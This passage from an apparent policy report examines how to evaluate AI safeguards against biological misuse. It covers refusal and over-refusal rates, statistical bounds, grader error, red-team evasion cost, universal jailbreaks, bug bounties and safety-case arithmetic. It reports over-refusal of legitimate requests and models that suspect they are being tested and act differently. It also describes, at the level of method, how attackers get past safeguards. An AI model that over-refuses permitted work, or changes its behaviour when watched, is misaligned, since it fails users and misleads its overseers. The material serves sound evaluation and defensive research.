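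A model can refuse more hazardous requests without refusing many more legitimate ones. Between May and July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal score rose 28 points on the hazardous set and changed by no more than about two points on the legitimate set. A provider that says its model must have a low refusal rate to be useful should have to show that it tried to make a similar improvement.

Meta reported higher rates of wrongful refusal, though for cyber security rather than biology. Muse Spark on its own wrongly refused 11.0 per cent of legitimate cyber questions. In the default chat mode of Meta AI, the product that adds further defences around the model, the rate was 30.3 per cent.

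Even a low rate of over-refusal affects many people, because nearly all users are honest. Suppose 100 in a million biology requests are harmful, and a system refuses 98 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the legitimate ones. It blocks 98 harmful requests and about 20,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than one refusal in 200 stops a harmful request. Complaints from legitimate users push the provider to loosen its safeguards, so a regulator has good reason to track the refusal rates for both harmful and legitimate requests over time.

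Some tests combine the two rates into one score. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, whose hazardous tasks look like ordinary research, the score is based on the harmonic mean

$$F = \frac{2rc}{r+c},$$

where $r$ is the share of hazardous tasks refused and $c$ the share of routine tasks completed. A system that refuses everything has $c = 0$ and scores zero. According to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), the test's developer, LatchBio, found that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2 per cent of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8 per cent of the routine ones, which gives a score of about 0.62. No other model exceeded 50 per cent on both. The best result in this test thus left about four in ten disguised hazards unrefused.

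A combined score stays the same if $r$ and $c$ are swapped, so it treats the two errors as equally bad. That suits a company like xAI, which writes that it regards over-refusal as just as serious a risk as aiding malicious use. A regulator concerned with weapons may well disagree, and can apply its own weights only if the company publishes both rates.

### What the number of trials supports

If a test of $n$ trials produces no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, so 300 clean trials support "under 1 per cent" and 3,000 support "under 0.1 per cent".

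Once there are some failures, the exact interval takes a little more work. Suppose a system refuses 98 requests out of 100. The lower end of the 95 per cent interval is the refusal rate $r$ at which a result this good would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time:

$$\sum_{k=98}^{100}\binom{100}{k}r^k(1-r)^{100-k}=0.025.$$

Solving for the true refusal rate gives a lower end of 93.0 per cent. The same reasoning, applied to the chance of a result this bad, gives an upper end of 99.8 per cent. The system's true failure rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 per cent, and a regulator cannot narrow that range from a hundred requests alone.

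The rate per request also differs from the chance that a persistent person succeeds. If each try fails to trigger a refusal with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ independent tries gets through with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests and each try is independent, the chance of getting at least one answer is 18 per cent after ten tries and 87 per cent after a hundred. One answer may not be worth much, because a weapons project involves many questions, but a 98 per cent refusal rate still gives less protection than it suggests against anyone who can keep trying.

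These formulas all assume independent trials, and real tests break that assumption. Ten replies to each of BioTIER's 398 hazardous requests make 3,980 replies per model, but a model that refuses a request once will usually refuse it again. With $m$ replies to each of $N$ requests, and a correlation $\rho$ between replies to the same request, the data are worth about

$$\frac{Nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the 3,980 replies are worth 437. A clean result would then support "under 0.7 per cent", while the raw count suggests a bound nearly ten times lower. And if every reply is a refusal, the data cannot show what $\rho$ is, so the cautious choice is to count only distinct requests.

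Dependence also changes an attacker's odds. Two systems could each answer 2 per cent of harmful requests in different ways. If the first has a 2 per cent chance of answering any request, someone who repeats one request a hundred times will probably get an answer. The second always answers two particular requests in a hundred and never answers the rest. Repeating a refused request doesn't help, but a person who finds one that the system answers can get an answer every time. The blind spot that SecureBio found suggests that real systems are closer to the second kind. Providers can also ban an account after a few suspicious requests, which makes a hundred tries harder than the arithmetic implies.

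Attackers also choose their own requests instead of drawing them from the evaluator's pool. They reword requests that the system refused and pursue any subject on which it seems to refuse less often, and experts who adapt their attacks succeed even more often. Running more trials from the pool will not reveal weaknesses that the pool doesn't cover.

### When the grader is wrong

Somebody or something has to decide whether each reply is a refusal, and with thousands of replies it is usually another language model. Let $p$ be the true rate of harmful answers, $a$ the share of harmful answers that the grader mistakes for refusals, and $b$ the share of refusals that it mistakes for answers. The measured failure rate is then on average

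$$p(1-a)+(1-p)b.$$

If the true failure rate is $p = 0.02$ and both of the grader's error rates are 4 per cent, the measured failure rate is 5.8 per cent, almost three times the true rate. Most of the apparent failures are grader errors. A test using this grader cannot distinguish a system that refuses 98 per cent of requests from one that refuses 99 per cent.

When the grader flags no failures, the problem is the opposite, because only $a$ matters. If the grader misses one harmful answer in five, 300 such replies support a claim that the failure rate is under 1.25 per cent, not under 1 per cent. If it misses half, they support only a claim that the rate is under 2 per cent.

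BioTIER's three graders agreed on about 96 per cent of the replies they judged, and SecureBio reports that agreement between people and models was similar. This is reassuring, but three small models could all make the same mistake if they failed to recognise that a specialised answer supplied what was requested. A provider can check for this by having experts reread a random sample of the replies marked as refusals. By the $3/n$ rule, if experts read 300 of them and find no harmful answer, fewer than 1 per cent of the marked refusals are likely to be wrong. To support a claim of 0.1 per cent, they would have to read 3,000 and find none, which is tedious but much cheaper than a laboratory trial.

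### Leaked questions and recognised tests

SecureBio lets AI developers use BioTIER before they release a model. That helps them find and repair weaknesses, but it also lets them train on the test questions, or on close imitations, which can raise the score without much changing how the model handles other requests. The SecureBio team acknowledges this danger and has held back some requests to detect it. A regulator should give more weight to a score on requests that the developer has never seen, but there have to be enough of them. With 100 requests, the interval runs from 93.0 to 99.8 per cent, so a fair amount of training to the test could go undetected.

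A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, even if it has never seen the questions. Meta found that 19.8 per cent of Muse Spark's samples from public benchmarks included a stated suspicion that it was being evaluated, compared with 2.0 per cent from internal ones. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, reported the highest rate of such awareness it had seen in any model. In its follow-up, Meta found evidence that this awareness changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to release the model.

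Counting how often a model says it suspects a test gives a minimum, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model voiced awareness of being tested in 9 per cent of cases across the company's automated behavior audits, and says that this does not rule out unspoken awareness.

A model may refuse more often when a request looks like a test, so the measured refusal rate may overstate how often it refuses in real use. An obviously dangerous question with no preceding conversation does look like a test. Evaluators could check for this effect by sending the same requests inside realistic conversations and comparing the rates. The problem should be smaller where a separate filter blocks requests, because the filter's decision does not depend on whether the main model detects a test.

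### Meta's 98 per cent

Meta concluded that Muse Spark without safeguards probably posed a "high" chemical and biological risk, and that its safeguards reduced this to "moderate or lower". Meta keeps many details of the safeguards secret to avoid weakening them, so refusal rates are a large part of the evidence outsiders can see.

The 98.0 per cent comes from an earlier version of BioTIER with 501 requests, all of which the system should refuse. If Meta sent each request once, about ten got an answer, and the exact 95 per cent interval runs from 96.4 to 99.0 per cent. This supports a failure rate below 4 per cent for direct requests of this kind, which is strong by the field's standards.

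The refusal rate also depends on the question set. Meta AI refused 86.7 per cent of the practical virology questions that SecureBio had marked for refusal, 94.3 per cent of similar questions about human pathogens, and 99.4 per cent of Meta's own chemical weapons set. Rival models refused far fewer of the virology questions, with 47.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.6 per cent for GPT-5.4. These results are some evidence that Meta had not merely tuned its system to BioTIER, unless it had tuned it to the other sets as well. Still, a fair summary of Meta AI's biology results would be "87 to 98 per cent, depending on the questions".

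The comparison with competitors is less reliable. Meta tested its own finished product with every safeguard in place, but tested the other companies' models through cloud interfaces, without the extra protections in their consumer apps. The report also gives two sets of figures for Meta's rivals. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 59.2 per cent of requests according to the summary and 61.5 per cent according to the detailed results. SecureBio measured 45.5 per cent in its first run, which used a different version of the requests. For Claude Opus 4.6, Meta's 95.4 per cent is close to SecureBio's 94.1, so Meta's method appears sound, and the difference in the Gemini figures may come from changes to Google's system.

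The summary of false refusals in Meta's report covers general and cyber requests but gives no rate for legitimate biology requests. A reader therefore can't tell how much of the 98 per cent depends on the model also refusing harmless questions. Outsiders would also have found the result hard to repeat, because Meta released Muse Spark only in its own products, without the programming interface that evaluators normally use to send hundreds of requests.

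Finally, the 98 per cent figure is for the April 2026 system. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* relies on the same safeguards for a variant that reasons for longer and performs better on dual-use tasks. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* includes a new chemical and biological assessment of a later version. Anyone who cites the figure for a current Meta model should check that it still applies.

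### xAI's one in twenty

xAI's framework of August 2025 stated that the company would deploy a system only if it answered "less than 1 out of 20" restricted queries. The queries came from an internal set of harmless and restricted biology and chemistry questions, which xAI had built with SecureBio. In an update dated 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) repeated the criterion in the same words.

A numerical limit is better than a promise of acceptable risk, because a company can fail to meet it. But this limit was loose. If a system answers just under 5 per cent of harmful requests, someone who makes ten independent tries has about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. It was also unclear whether the limit applied to the measured rate or the true one. A system that answers 4 queries out of 100 passes on the measured rate, but the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its true rate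 is 8.9 per cent. To show with the same confidence that its true rate is below 5 per cent, a system could answer at most one query in the hundred.

The system card for Grok 4.20, published in April 2026 while the criterion was in force, does not report a result on the restricted set. It states, without a figure, that a filter "refuses almost all direct requests" about restricted chemical and biological knowledge. It does report a violation rate of 0.00 on several thousand requests that break xAI's general safety policy. Because that rate is rounded to two decimals, up to 5 answers in a thousand could still have been harmful. The same card gives violation rates of 0.14 for chat conversations in an automated audit and 0.30 for a set of malicious tasks that the model had to carry out as an agent. Those tests cover crimes such as fraud and harassment, not specifically weapons, but they show that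 a perfect score on one set of single questions may reveal little about other uses.

SecureBio, an outside tester, found that Grok 4.20 answered about 20 per cent of BioTIER's hazardous requests in May and 32 per cent in July. These results mean that xAI's published evidence was too limited to settle whether it had broken its own rule. They do not prove that it had, because the rule referred to a different set of questions and the framework also allowed answers that anyone could easily find online.

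The rule has since been dropped. In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) says it will release a model only if it determines, from the evidence as a whole, that the risks are acceptable. The framework sets no maximum answer rate, so a regulator who obtained the test set, the number of queries and the number answered would no longer have a published limit to check the result against.

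## Red-team reports and the effort needed to defeat safeguards

Refusal rates are weak evidence of how well safeguards work against people who keep trying to get past them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all harmful requests, for every system they tested. The answers they obtained were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. A system that refuses 98 per cent of a fixed set of questions may therefore refuse hardly any of them once someone uses a universal jailbreak.

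Experts have always managed to beat the safeguards so far, so it is more useful to ask how much work it took than whether they succeeded. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that red-team attackers interact with the model and adapt as they go, which is why a red-team exercise can measure this work. The measure is evasion cost, the time and effort a person must spend to get a given number of harmful requests answered despite the safeguards.

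### Measuring evasion cost

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out a design for an imaginary developer. Experts on the threat write a set of requests that represents the routes to harm. Members of the red team then try to get the safeguarded system to answer those requests, in any order and with any input they like. Graders give each answer a score between 0, for no help at all, and 1, for an answer as helpful as the unsafeguarded model's. If $g_{ij}(t)$ is the best score that member $i$ has obtained on request $j$ after $t$ hours, that member's evasion-cost curve is

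$$E_i(t)=\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_{ij}(t),$$

which can rise from 0 to the number of requests, $N$.

A red-team report needs to show how the number of harmful answers grows with time spent, because the time to the first one can mislead. Suppose testers try the same 100 requests on two systems, and the first harmful answer takes five hours on each. On one system, the same method then works for all the other requests, and the remaining 99 answers take an hour in total. On the other, every further answer takes another five hours, so the full set takes 500 hours. If the report gave only the time to the first success, the two systems would look equally hard to defeat, although a weapons project needs many answers.

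If the company kept banning its testers' accounts, they would spend less time looking for weaknesses and the results would be erratic. Clymer and colleagues propose letting testers continue, telling them when a real user would have been banned, and adding a time penalty for each ban. A separate team would set the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. With $b$ bans and $c$ hours for each new account, $t$ hours of work count as $t + bc$. For example, ten hours of work with four bans, at three hours per new account, count as 22 hours.

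The value of $c$ may be unreliable because some ways of getting an account are illegal, so testers cannot try them and the developer has to rely on expert judgement. If the developer overestimates $c$, its safeguards look stronger even though testers spent no more time attacking them.

### Who attacks, and what counts as success

The effort needed to evade the same system's safeguards depends on the kind of attacker. Clymer and colleagues consider a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. For a cautious estimate of the effort this novice would need, the testers should on average be more competent than the novice, with at least the same resources and a good reason to try hard. Paying testers for results is probably better than paying a fixed fee, because a tester on a fixed fee can stop when the work gets tedious.

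Testers need some scientific knowledge to tell whether an answer would help, and they need to know how to manipulate a language model. Many will have only one of these skills. A team of skilled jailbreakers without a biologist may count a confident but wrong answer as a success. The testers' knowledge of the system also matters. Someone who has seen how the filters work should get through faster than an outsider, so it is more reassuring when a well-informed team takes a long time to evade them.

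The requests used in a red-team test have to match the claim the provider is making. Knight, Kritz and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that red-teaming research as a whole has prioritised the wrong problems. They want tests based on clear product rules and realistic attackers, and they want testers to attack the whole system instead of the model alone. By that standard, getting a chatbot to write something offensive doesn't show whether it would help someone build a weapon.

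Grading the answers an attack obtains is harder than grading refusals. AISI warns that its measure, whether the model complies, does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Comparing each answer with the unsafeguarded model's answer shows how much the attack or the safeguards degraded it. But if the unsafeguarded model is wrong, an answer can match it, scoring 1, and still give no real help. The provider therefore needs an uplift study, which tests whether the model helps people, as well as a measure of the effort needed to defeat its safeguards.

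### The five steps and GovAI's proposed standard

A red-team result is hard to judge unless the developer has said beforehand what its safeguards should achieve. In February 2025 the AI Security Institute published a five-step process for evaluating safeguards against misuse. A regulator could ask for a document from each step.

1. **Requirements.** The developer turns its usage rules into requirements for the safeguards. A rule that users may not do something becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent it. The document should also name the threat actors and any assumptions.
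2. **Plan.** The developer lists and describes the safeguards it will use in the deployed system. It may keep commercially sensitive details from some readers. Protection against theft of the model falls outside the process.
3. **Evidence.** The developer collects red-team results for the whole system or its components, results on fixed question sets, and results of automated attacks. Third parties either gather some of this evidence or assess what the developer gathered.
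4. **Regular reassessment.** The developer plans repeat tests, since new jailbreaks appear after release and test methods improve.
5. **Decision.** The developer writes a justification that the evidence and the plan for reassessment together satisfy the requirements. Outsiders review and criticise it, and the public may get a redacted version.

Setting the requirements first makes it harder for a company to choose a target that fits its results. But the process has no pass mark and the developer makes the final decision, so two companies could complete all five steps and release systems of very different strength.

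*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a June 2026 paper from the research organisation GovAI, proposes ways to make such results comparable. Two of its seven recommendations concern shared measures. One is that companies report results on common benchmarks, broken down by category of biological risk, along with the rate of false alarms on harmless requests. The other is that they report in a standard form how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs when they do.

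GovAI also wants companies to report on each major deployment configuration separately, specify how the requirements tighten as biological uplift grows within a capability tier, and explain how they reassess safeguards after new findings. Its remaining recommendations would give vetted researchers access to more capable models, with extra oversight wherever a company relaxes its restrictions.

Separate reports for each configuration are probably the most useful of these for a claim about weapons. Attackers can choose where to attack. If a company offers the same model in $k$ configurations, with evasion costs $T_1, \dots, T_k$, the cost that counts is

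$$\min(T_1, \dots, T_k).$$

Even a long and expensive test of the company's own chat application provides little assurance if a partner's platform offers the same model with fewer filters.

The report also sketches "safeguard levels", composite grades that would indicate whether a deployment's safeguards are adequate against a given threat actor. A regulator could write such a grade into a rule. GovAI calls the framework preliminary, and the accuracy of the grades depends heavily on how it combines the component scores. An attacker who has to get past an identity check and then a filter needs enough effort to defeat both, while one who can choose between two products only has to defeat the easier one. Averaging all the scores would misstate the effort required in both cases.

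### How long it takes AISI's experts

AISI publishes how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Xander Davies calls this a "pretty rough metric", but no other government body has published comparable figures as plainly.

| What the testers compared | Longer time | Shorter time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, on biological misuse | Over 7 hours (later system) | 10 minutes (earlier system) |
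| One model, on different kinds of request | About 5 hours (biological misuse) | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) |
| Recent models from different providers | About 5 hours | About 30 minutes |

The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change from minutes to hours as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". This overstates the result, because AISI compared two particular systems, and its experts beat the earlier one with an attack that was already public but had to invent an attack for the later one. The ratio therefore compares the time an expert needs to apply a known method (ten minutes) with the time an expert needs to find a new one (seven hours). The improvement is real, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours, but the ratio is weak evidence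 about the industry as a whole. Results also differ widely between providers and between subjects.

Most of the difference seems to come from how hard each company worked on its defences. AISI compared models' general capability with their resistance to attack and found almost no relation ($R^2 = 0.097$, so capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation). A provider therefore can't argue that its new model is harder to misuse because it is more capable.

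Hours of human work may also be growing outdated as a measure of effort. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software searches for jailbreaks, a report needs to give the number of queries and the computing cost as well as the hours.

### What bounties show

A bounty pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. In 2025, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of an unreleased system on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) topics. The company was preparing the stronger protections that its policy required for more capable models.

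OpenAI has changed the terms of its bounties several times. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered 25,000 dollars to the first person whose single prompt got answers to all ten biological and chemical questions without triggering moderation, and 10,000 dollars to the first team to do it with several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the set to five biology questions and covered the model in only one product, the desktop version of OpenAI's coding tool Codex. In July 2026, the *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) made the bounty a continuing private programme and raised the top reward to 50,000 dollars for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

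OpenAI did not state in its July announcement how many people took part in the earlier round, how long they worked or whether anyone won. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, so they are unlikely to make these details public. OpenAI deserves credit for paying people to look for weaknesses, but an outsider cannot use the bounty as evidence that the safeguards held.

Even a published null result would need careful reading. A real attacker can use several prompts. The GPT-5 bounty had a separate prize for people who did so, but the GPT-5.5 terms leave rewards for partial wins to OpenAI's discretion. The size of the reward also limits how hard people try. Suppose an expert values her time at 100 dollars an hour and thinks she has a one-in-ten chance of winning 25,000 dollars. Her expected prize is 2,500 dollars, which pays for 25 hours. If nobody claims the reward, the safeguards may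 just take more than 25 hours to defeat. Some people will work longer for reputation or enjoyment, but outsiders would only know that if the company reported their hours.

### "No universal jailbreak found"

A dispute over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how much red-team findings depend on what counts as a successful attack. The dispute was about cyber attacks, but a similar one could easily arise over biology. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards before release, and none of them found a universal jailbreak.

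Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. That may be right, and a narrow jailbreak is consistent with the earlier claim, which was about universal ones. But nobody had agreed in advance which findings would justify withdrawing a model. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes the officials' response as improvised.

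Anthropic and several partners have since begun drafting a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic proposes to score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily people can obtain it. The scores add up to a provisional level from 0 to 4, which assessors may raise but not lower.

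A biological version would be useful, but it would need a second baseline. The draft counts other AI models among the existing tools and gives the lowest level to any jailbreak that adds nothing beyond those tools, whatever its other scores. Under this rule, a jailbreak that unlocked dangerous help with weapons would get the lowest level if a rival's model already gave the same help. Assessors would therefore also need to score jailbreaks against internet search alone. Uplift studies of open-weight models need this second comparison for the same reason.

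### What a usable report contains

*STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers report chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts. It covers what a test measures, how evaluators ran it and how the result informed decisions. Red-team reports need a similar standard. They also need to distinguish what evaluators examined from what their findings can establish, as NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) does. For instance, an attack on a finished product does not measure what the model itself can do.

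The following contents would let a regulator judge the result.

| Part | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, product, test dates, and which safeguards were active |
| Requirement | Which attackers the safeguards should stop, and from doing what |
| Team | Number of people, their scientific and jailbreaking skills, their pay, and what they knew about the system |
| Effort | Hours for each person, number of queries, and computing cost |
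| Requests | Number and categories, who wrote them, and whether the developer had seen them |
| Grading | The scale, the definition of success, the date when evaluators fixed both, and the graders' error rate |
| Results | Every full and partial success, each person's evasion-cost curve, and the time added for bans |
| Repairs | What the company changed and when, the result of a retest, and the effect on harmless requests |
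| Omissions | What the company withheld, why, and who has seen it |

Some outside testers already do work that would fill in parts of this table. SecureBio tests model versions as close as possible to those developers will deploy, with the same tools and safeguards. It also asks for access to a version without safety filters or safety training.

Companies will be most tempted to leave out the successful attacks. AISI has broken every system it has tested, so a report with no successful attacks more likely reflects a weak test than a perfect system. A report that lists several, with the hours each one took and the repair that followed, is better evidence that the testers tried.

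Repairs need a retest by someone other than the people who made them. After the Amazon finding, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It says a US government testing centre examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. It also admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding. These disclosures cover much of what the table lists. But the 99 per cent figure applies to one technique, and an attacker whose method stops working will look for a variation. A better retest would give the original attackers more time to attack the repaired system and report a new curve showing the effort needed to evade its safeguards.

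OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a less satisfactory case. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for harmful cyber requests. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore measures the effort needed to defeat the earlier safeguards, and there is no independent figure for the final version.

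The public version of a report can give counts, times and categories while leaving out the attack methods and the most dangerous requests. A regulator, or an evaluator with the right clearance, has to see those too, or nobody outside the company can check the grades or repeat the test. The need to keep those details secret does not justify leaving out everything else. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* criticised Google DeepMind for a report with almost no information about its biological safeguards, when OpenAI and Anthropic had both published reasonable outlines of theirs.

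### Does the result measure the team or the system?

Sceptics object, with some justification, that "none found in $N$ hours" measures the red team much more than the system. If a team finds universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, the $3/n$ rule for refusal tests also applies to hours of searching. After 3,000 hours without a success, the true rate could still be one per thousand hours. If equally skilled attackers spend 10,000 hours on the system after release, they could find ten.

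Even this is optimistic, because it treats every hour as a fresh attempt, when a person's hundredth hour will often repeat ideas from the first ten. Counting people is safer. If 20 testers spend 40 hours each (800 hours in total) and none succeeds, up to 14 per cent of similar people might still succeed in 40 hours each.

Evaluators can report the red team's effort, skill and incentives, and can also vary them. If the same team attacks two systems, its skill affects how long both attacks take, so the difference in time is some evidence about the systems. If several teams attack one system, the spread in their results shows how much the outcome depends on the attacker. If inside knowledge cuts the time from 50 hours to 5, the safeguards rely heavily on secrecy. The company can also leave a known weakness in a test copy. If the team misses it, its failure to find others is little evidence that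 there are none.

Two teams that work independently can even give a rough estimate of what both have missed. Biologists use the same method to count animals. If one team finds $a$ weaknesses, the other finds $b$, and $m$ of them are the same, the total is about

$$\frac{ab}{m}.$$

If one team finds 12 weaknesses and the other finds 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 20, of which the teams have found 16. If only 2 are in common, the estimated total is 60, of which they have found 20. The method assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will find the easy ones, so the estimate will usually be too low.

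Jailbreak sharing remains a problem even with more careful testing. Clymer and colleagues require testers who are more competent than the average individual novice, but a novice may not have to find a jailbreak if someone posts or sells one. The novice then needs only the time it takes to obtain and apply it, which for AISI's experts was once ten minutes. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues would keep the red team working after release, with access to jailbreaks circulating on social media and black markets, and would have the developer buy any that a novice could afford. A provider should therefore report both how long its testers needed to invent an attack and how long the company takes to find and block one that others are already sharing.

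## From test results to a claim about risk

A red-team exercise produces a number of hours, a refusal test produces a percentage, and an uplift study produces a difference between two groups. The provider has to prove a claim about residual risk, so someone has to explain how these results together support it. In other hazardous industries, that explanation is called a safety case.

### What goes into a safety case

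A safety case starts from a broad claim, such as that a system poses no unacceptable risk, and breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* traces safety cases to industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car making. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) adapt the method to AI models in *Safety case template for frontier AI*.

Writers of safety cases commonly get from test results to a claim about risk in two ways. They can split the claim into parts, such as one for each route to harm, or replace a claim that nobody can test with a similar one that somebody can. For example, a model's failure at a harmless proxy task can stand in for failure at the real one. Splitting the claim works only if the list of routes is complete, and using a proxy works only if it resembles the real task. Goemans and colleagues want the safety case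 to state these assumptions, along with any "defeaters", the reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. A regulator who rejects the conclusion can then say which step is wrong.

Goemans and colleagues' template covers cyber attacks, and in it they argue that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm. If the model has that ability, the provider needs what they call a control argument, which is that existing safeguards prevent the system from doing that harm.

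### A worked case, claim by claim

The red-team design by Clymer and colleagues is part of a complete control argument for a hypothetical AI assistant. The developer has already found that the assistant would give meaningful uplift without safeguards, so the developer relies on refusal training, filters, identity checks, account bans, a bounty for jailbreaks, and daily updates to fix newly found weaknesses. The argument's top claim is that the assistant, with these safeguards, does not increase the risk of a class of large-scale harm by more than a threshold $T$, which could be measured in expected deaths per year.

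| Claim | Evidence in the worked case | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one pathway | Experts' reading of capability tests | Judgement, informed by data |
| The test requests represent that pathway | Expert assessment | Judgement |
| The red team is at least as capable as the novices | Hiring, pay and access | Records, plus judgement |
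| Evading the safeguards takes a certain amount of time | Evasion-cost curves | Data, with judgement about illegal methods |
| The risk calculation does not understate the risk | Expert assessment of its assumptions and inputs | Judgement |
| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | Written policy | A promise |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Written policy, and a view that no outsider is likely to remove them | A promise, plus judgement |

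Only the curves showing how hard the safeguards are to evade come mainly from measurement. The claim that there is only one pathway to harm matters most, because if it is wrong, the developer could prove everything else and still miss the danger. That claim also limits the case to novices, so a provider would need a separate case for trained scientists.

Clymer and colleagues want the evaluation to be conservative, meaning that any errors should overstate the risk. A regulator could check some of the evidence for this. The developer hires red-team members with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them large sums for success and gives them no shares in the company. It also trains the model on their attacks only as part of its routine repair of weaknesses.

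Other parts are harder to check. In the test, the developer repairs weaknesses after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first, but in the live service it does so only every 24 hours. The experts consider this fair because they think a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day. If they are wrong, the test overstates the protection, because a real attacker could collect dozens of answers before the next repair.

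The case also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. This assumption rests partly on the fact that the language models of 2025 did not seem able to fake good behavior reliably enough to pass safety testing. Meta has since found that Muse Spark often suspects it is being tested. A developer would have to defend the assumption again for each new model.

### From evasion time to risk

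The developer converts hours into risk with an uplift model, which here means a formula, not a language model. Let $a$ be the expected number of attempts per year and $D$ the expected damage per successful attempt. Different actors give up after different lengths of time, so let $f(t)$ be the probability density of the time $t$ that an actor will spend. Finally, let $p(t)$ be the chance that an attempt lasting $t$ succeeds. The yearly risk is

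$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt,$$

or attempts times damage times the average chance of success. The developer calculates this once with $p_{\text{none}}$, the success curve when nobody has the assistant, and once with $p_{\text{post}}$, the curve when people have the assistant with its safeguards. The uplift is the difference:

$$U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}.$$

The paper's formula for $R_{\text{none}}$ contains a misprint. It uses $p_{\text{pre}}$, the curve for the unsafeguarded assistant, although the definition of $R_{\text{none}}$ requires the curve without AI. The calculations below use the corrected form.

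The red team's results enter through $p_{\text{post}}$. Suppose a novice with the unsafeguarded assistant makes $Q$ requests a day, so that $r$ requests take $r/Q$ days. With safeguards, the novice also needs $\tau(r)$ days to get those $r$ requests answered, a figure that the developer reads off the evasion-cost curves. The novice then reaches the same chance of success, only later:

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+\tau(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

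In this model, safeguards work by using up attackers' time, so some attackers give up before they get as far as they would have with the unsafeguarded assistant.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 10 attempts a year and each success does 1 unit of damage.

| | Actors who give 30 days | Actors who give 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actors | 80% | 20% |
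| Chance of success without AI | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Chance with the unsafeguarded assistant | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Chance with the safeguarded assistant | 0.0002 | 0.0015 |

The three risks are

$$R_{\text{none}} = 10\,(0.8\times0.0001+0.2\times0.001)=0.0028,$$

$$R_{\text{pre}} = 10\,(0.8\times0.001+0.2\times0.01)=0.028,$$

$$R_{\text{post}} = 10\,(0.8\times0.0002+0.2\times0.0015)=0.0046.$$

The safeguards reduce the uplift by about 93 per cent, from 0.0252 to 0.0018. The remaining uplift amounts to about one extra success every 550 years. The misprinted formula would give $0.0046-0.028$, a negative number, which would imply that releasing the assistant reduces risk.

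The result is very sensitive to evasion time. Suppose the chance of success with the unsafeguarded assistant rises smoothly between the two points in the table, as $0.001\,(t/30)^{1.91}$. It reaches 0.0015 after about 37 days, so a persistent actor with 100 days has spent 63 of them getting past the safeguards. If the red team overestimated this time and it is really 47 days, the actor has 53 productive days and a 0.003 chance of success. With everything else unchanged, correcting this 16-day error raises the uplift from 0.0018 to 0.0048, a factor of 2.7.

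If there are 100 attempts a year instead of 10, the safeguards still remove 93 per cent of the uplift, but the remaining uplift is ten times larger. A provider that reports only the percentage removed therefore hasn't shown that the risk is below any threshold. To show that, it needs estimates of $a$ and $D$, which no test of the model can provide.

### Where the assumptions break down

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the formula. They admit that some are false, but say that a developer can make all of them conservative. This is easier for some assumptions than for others.

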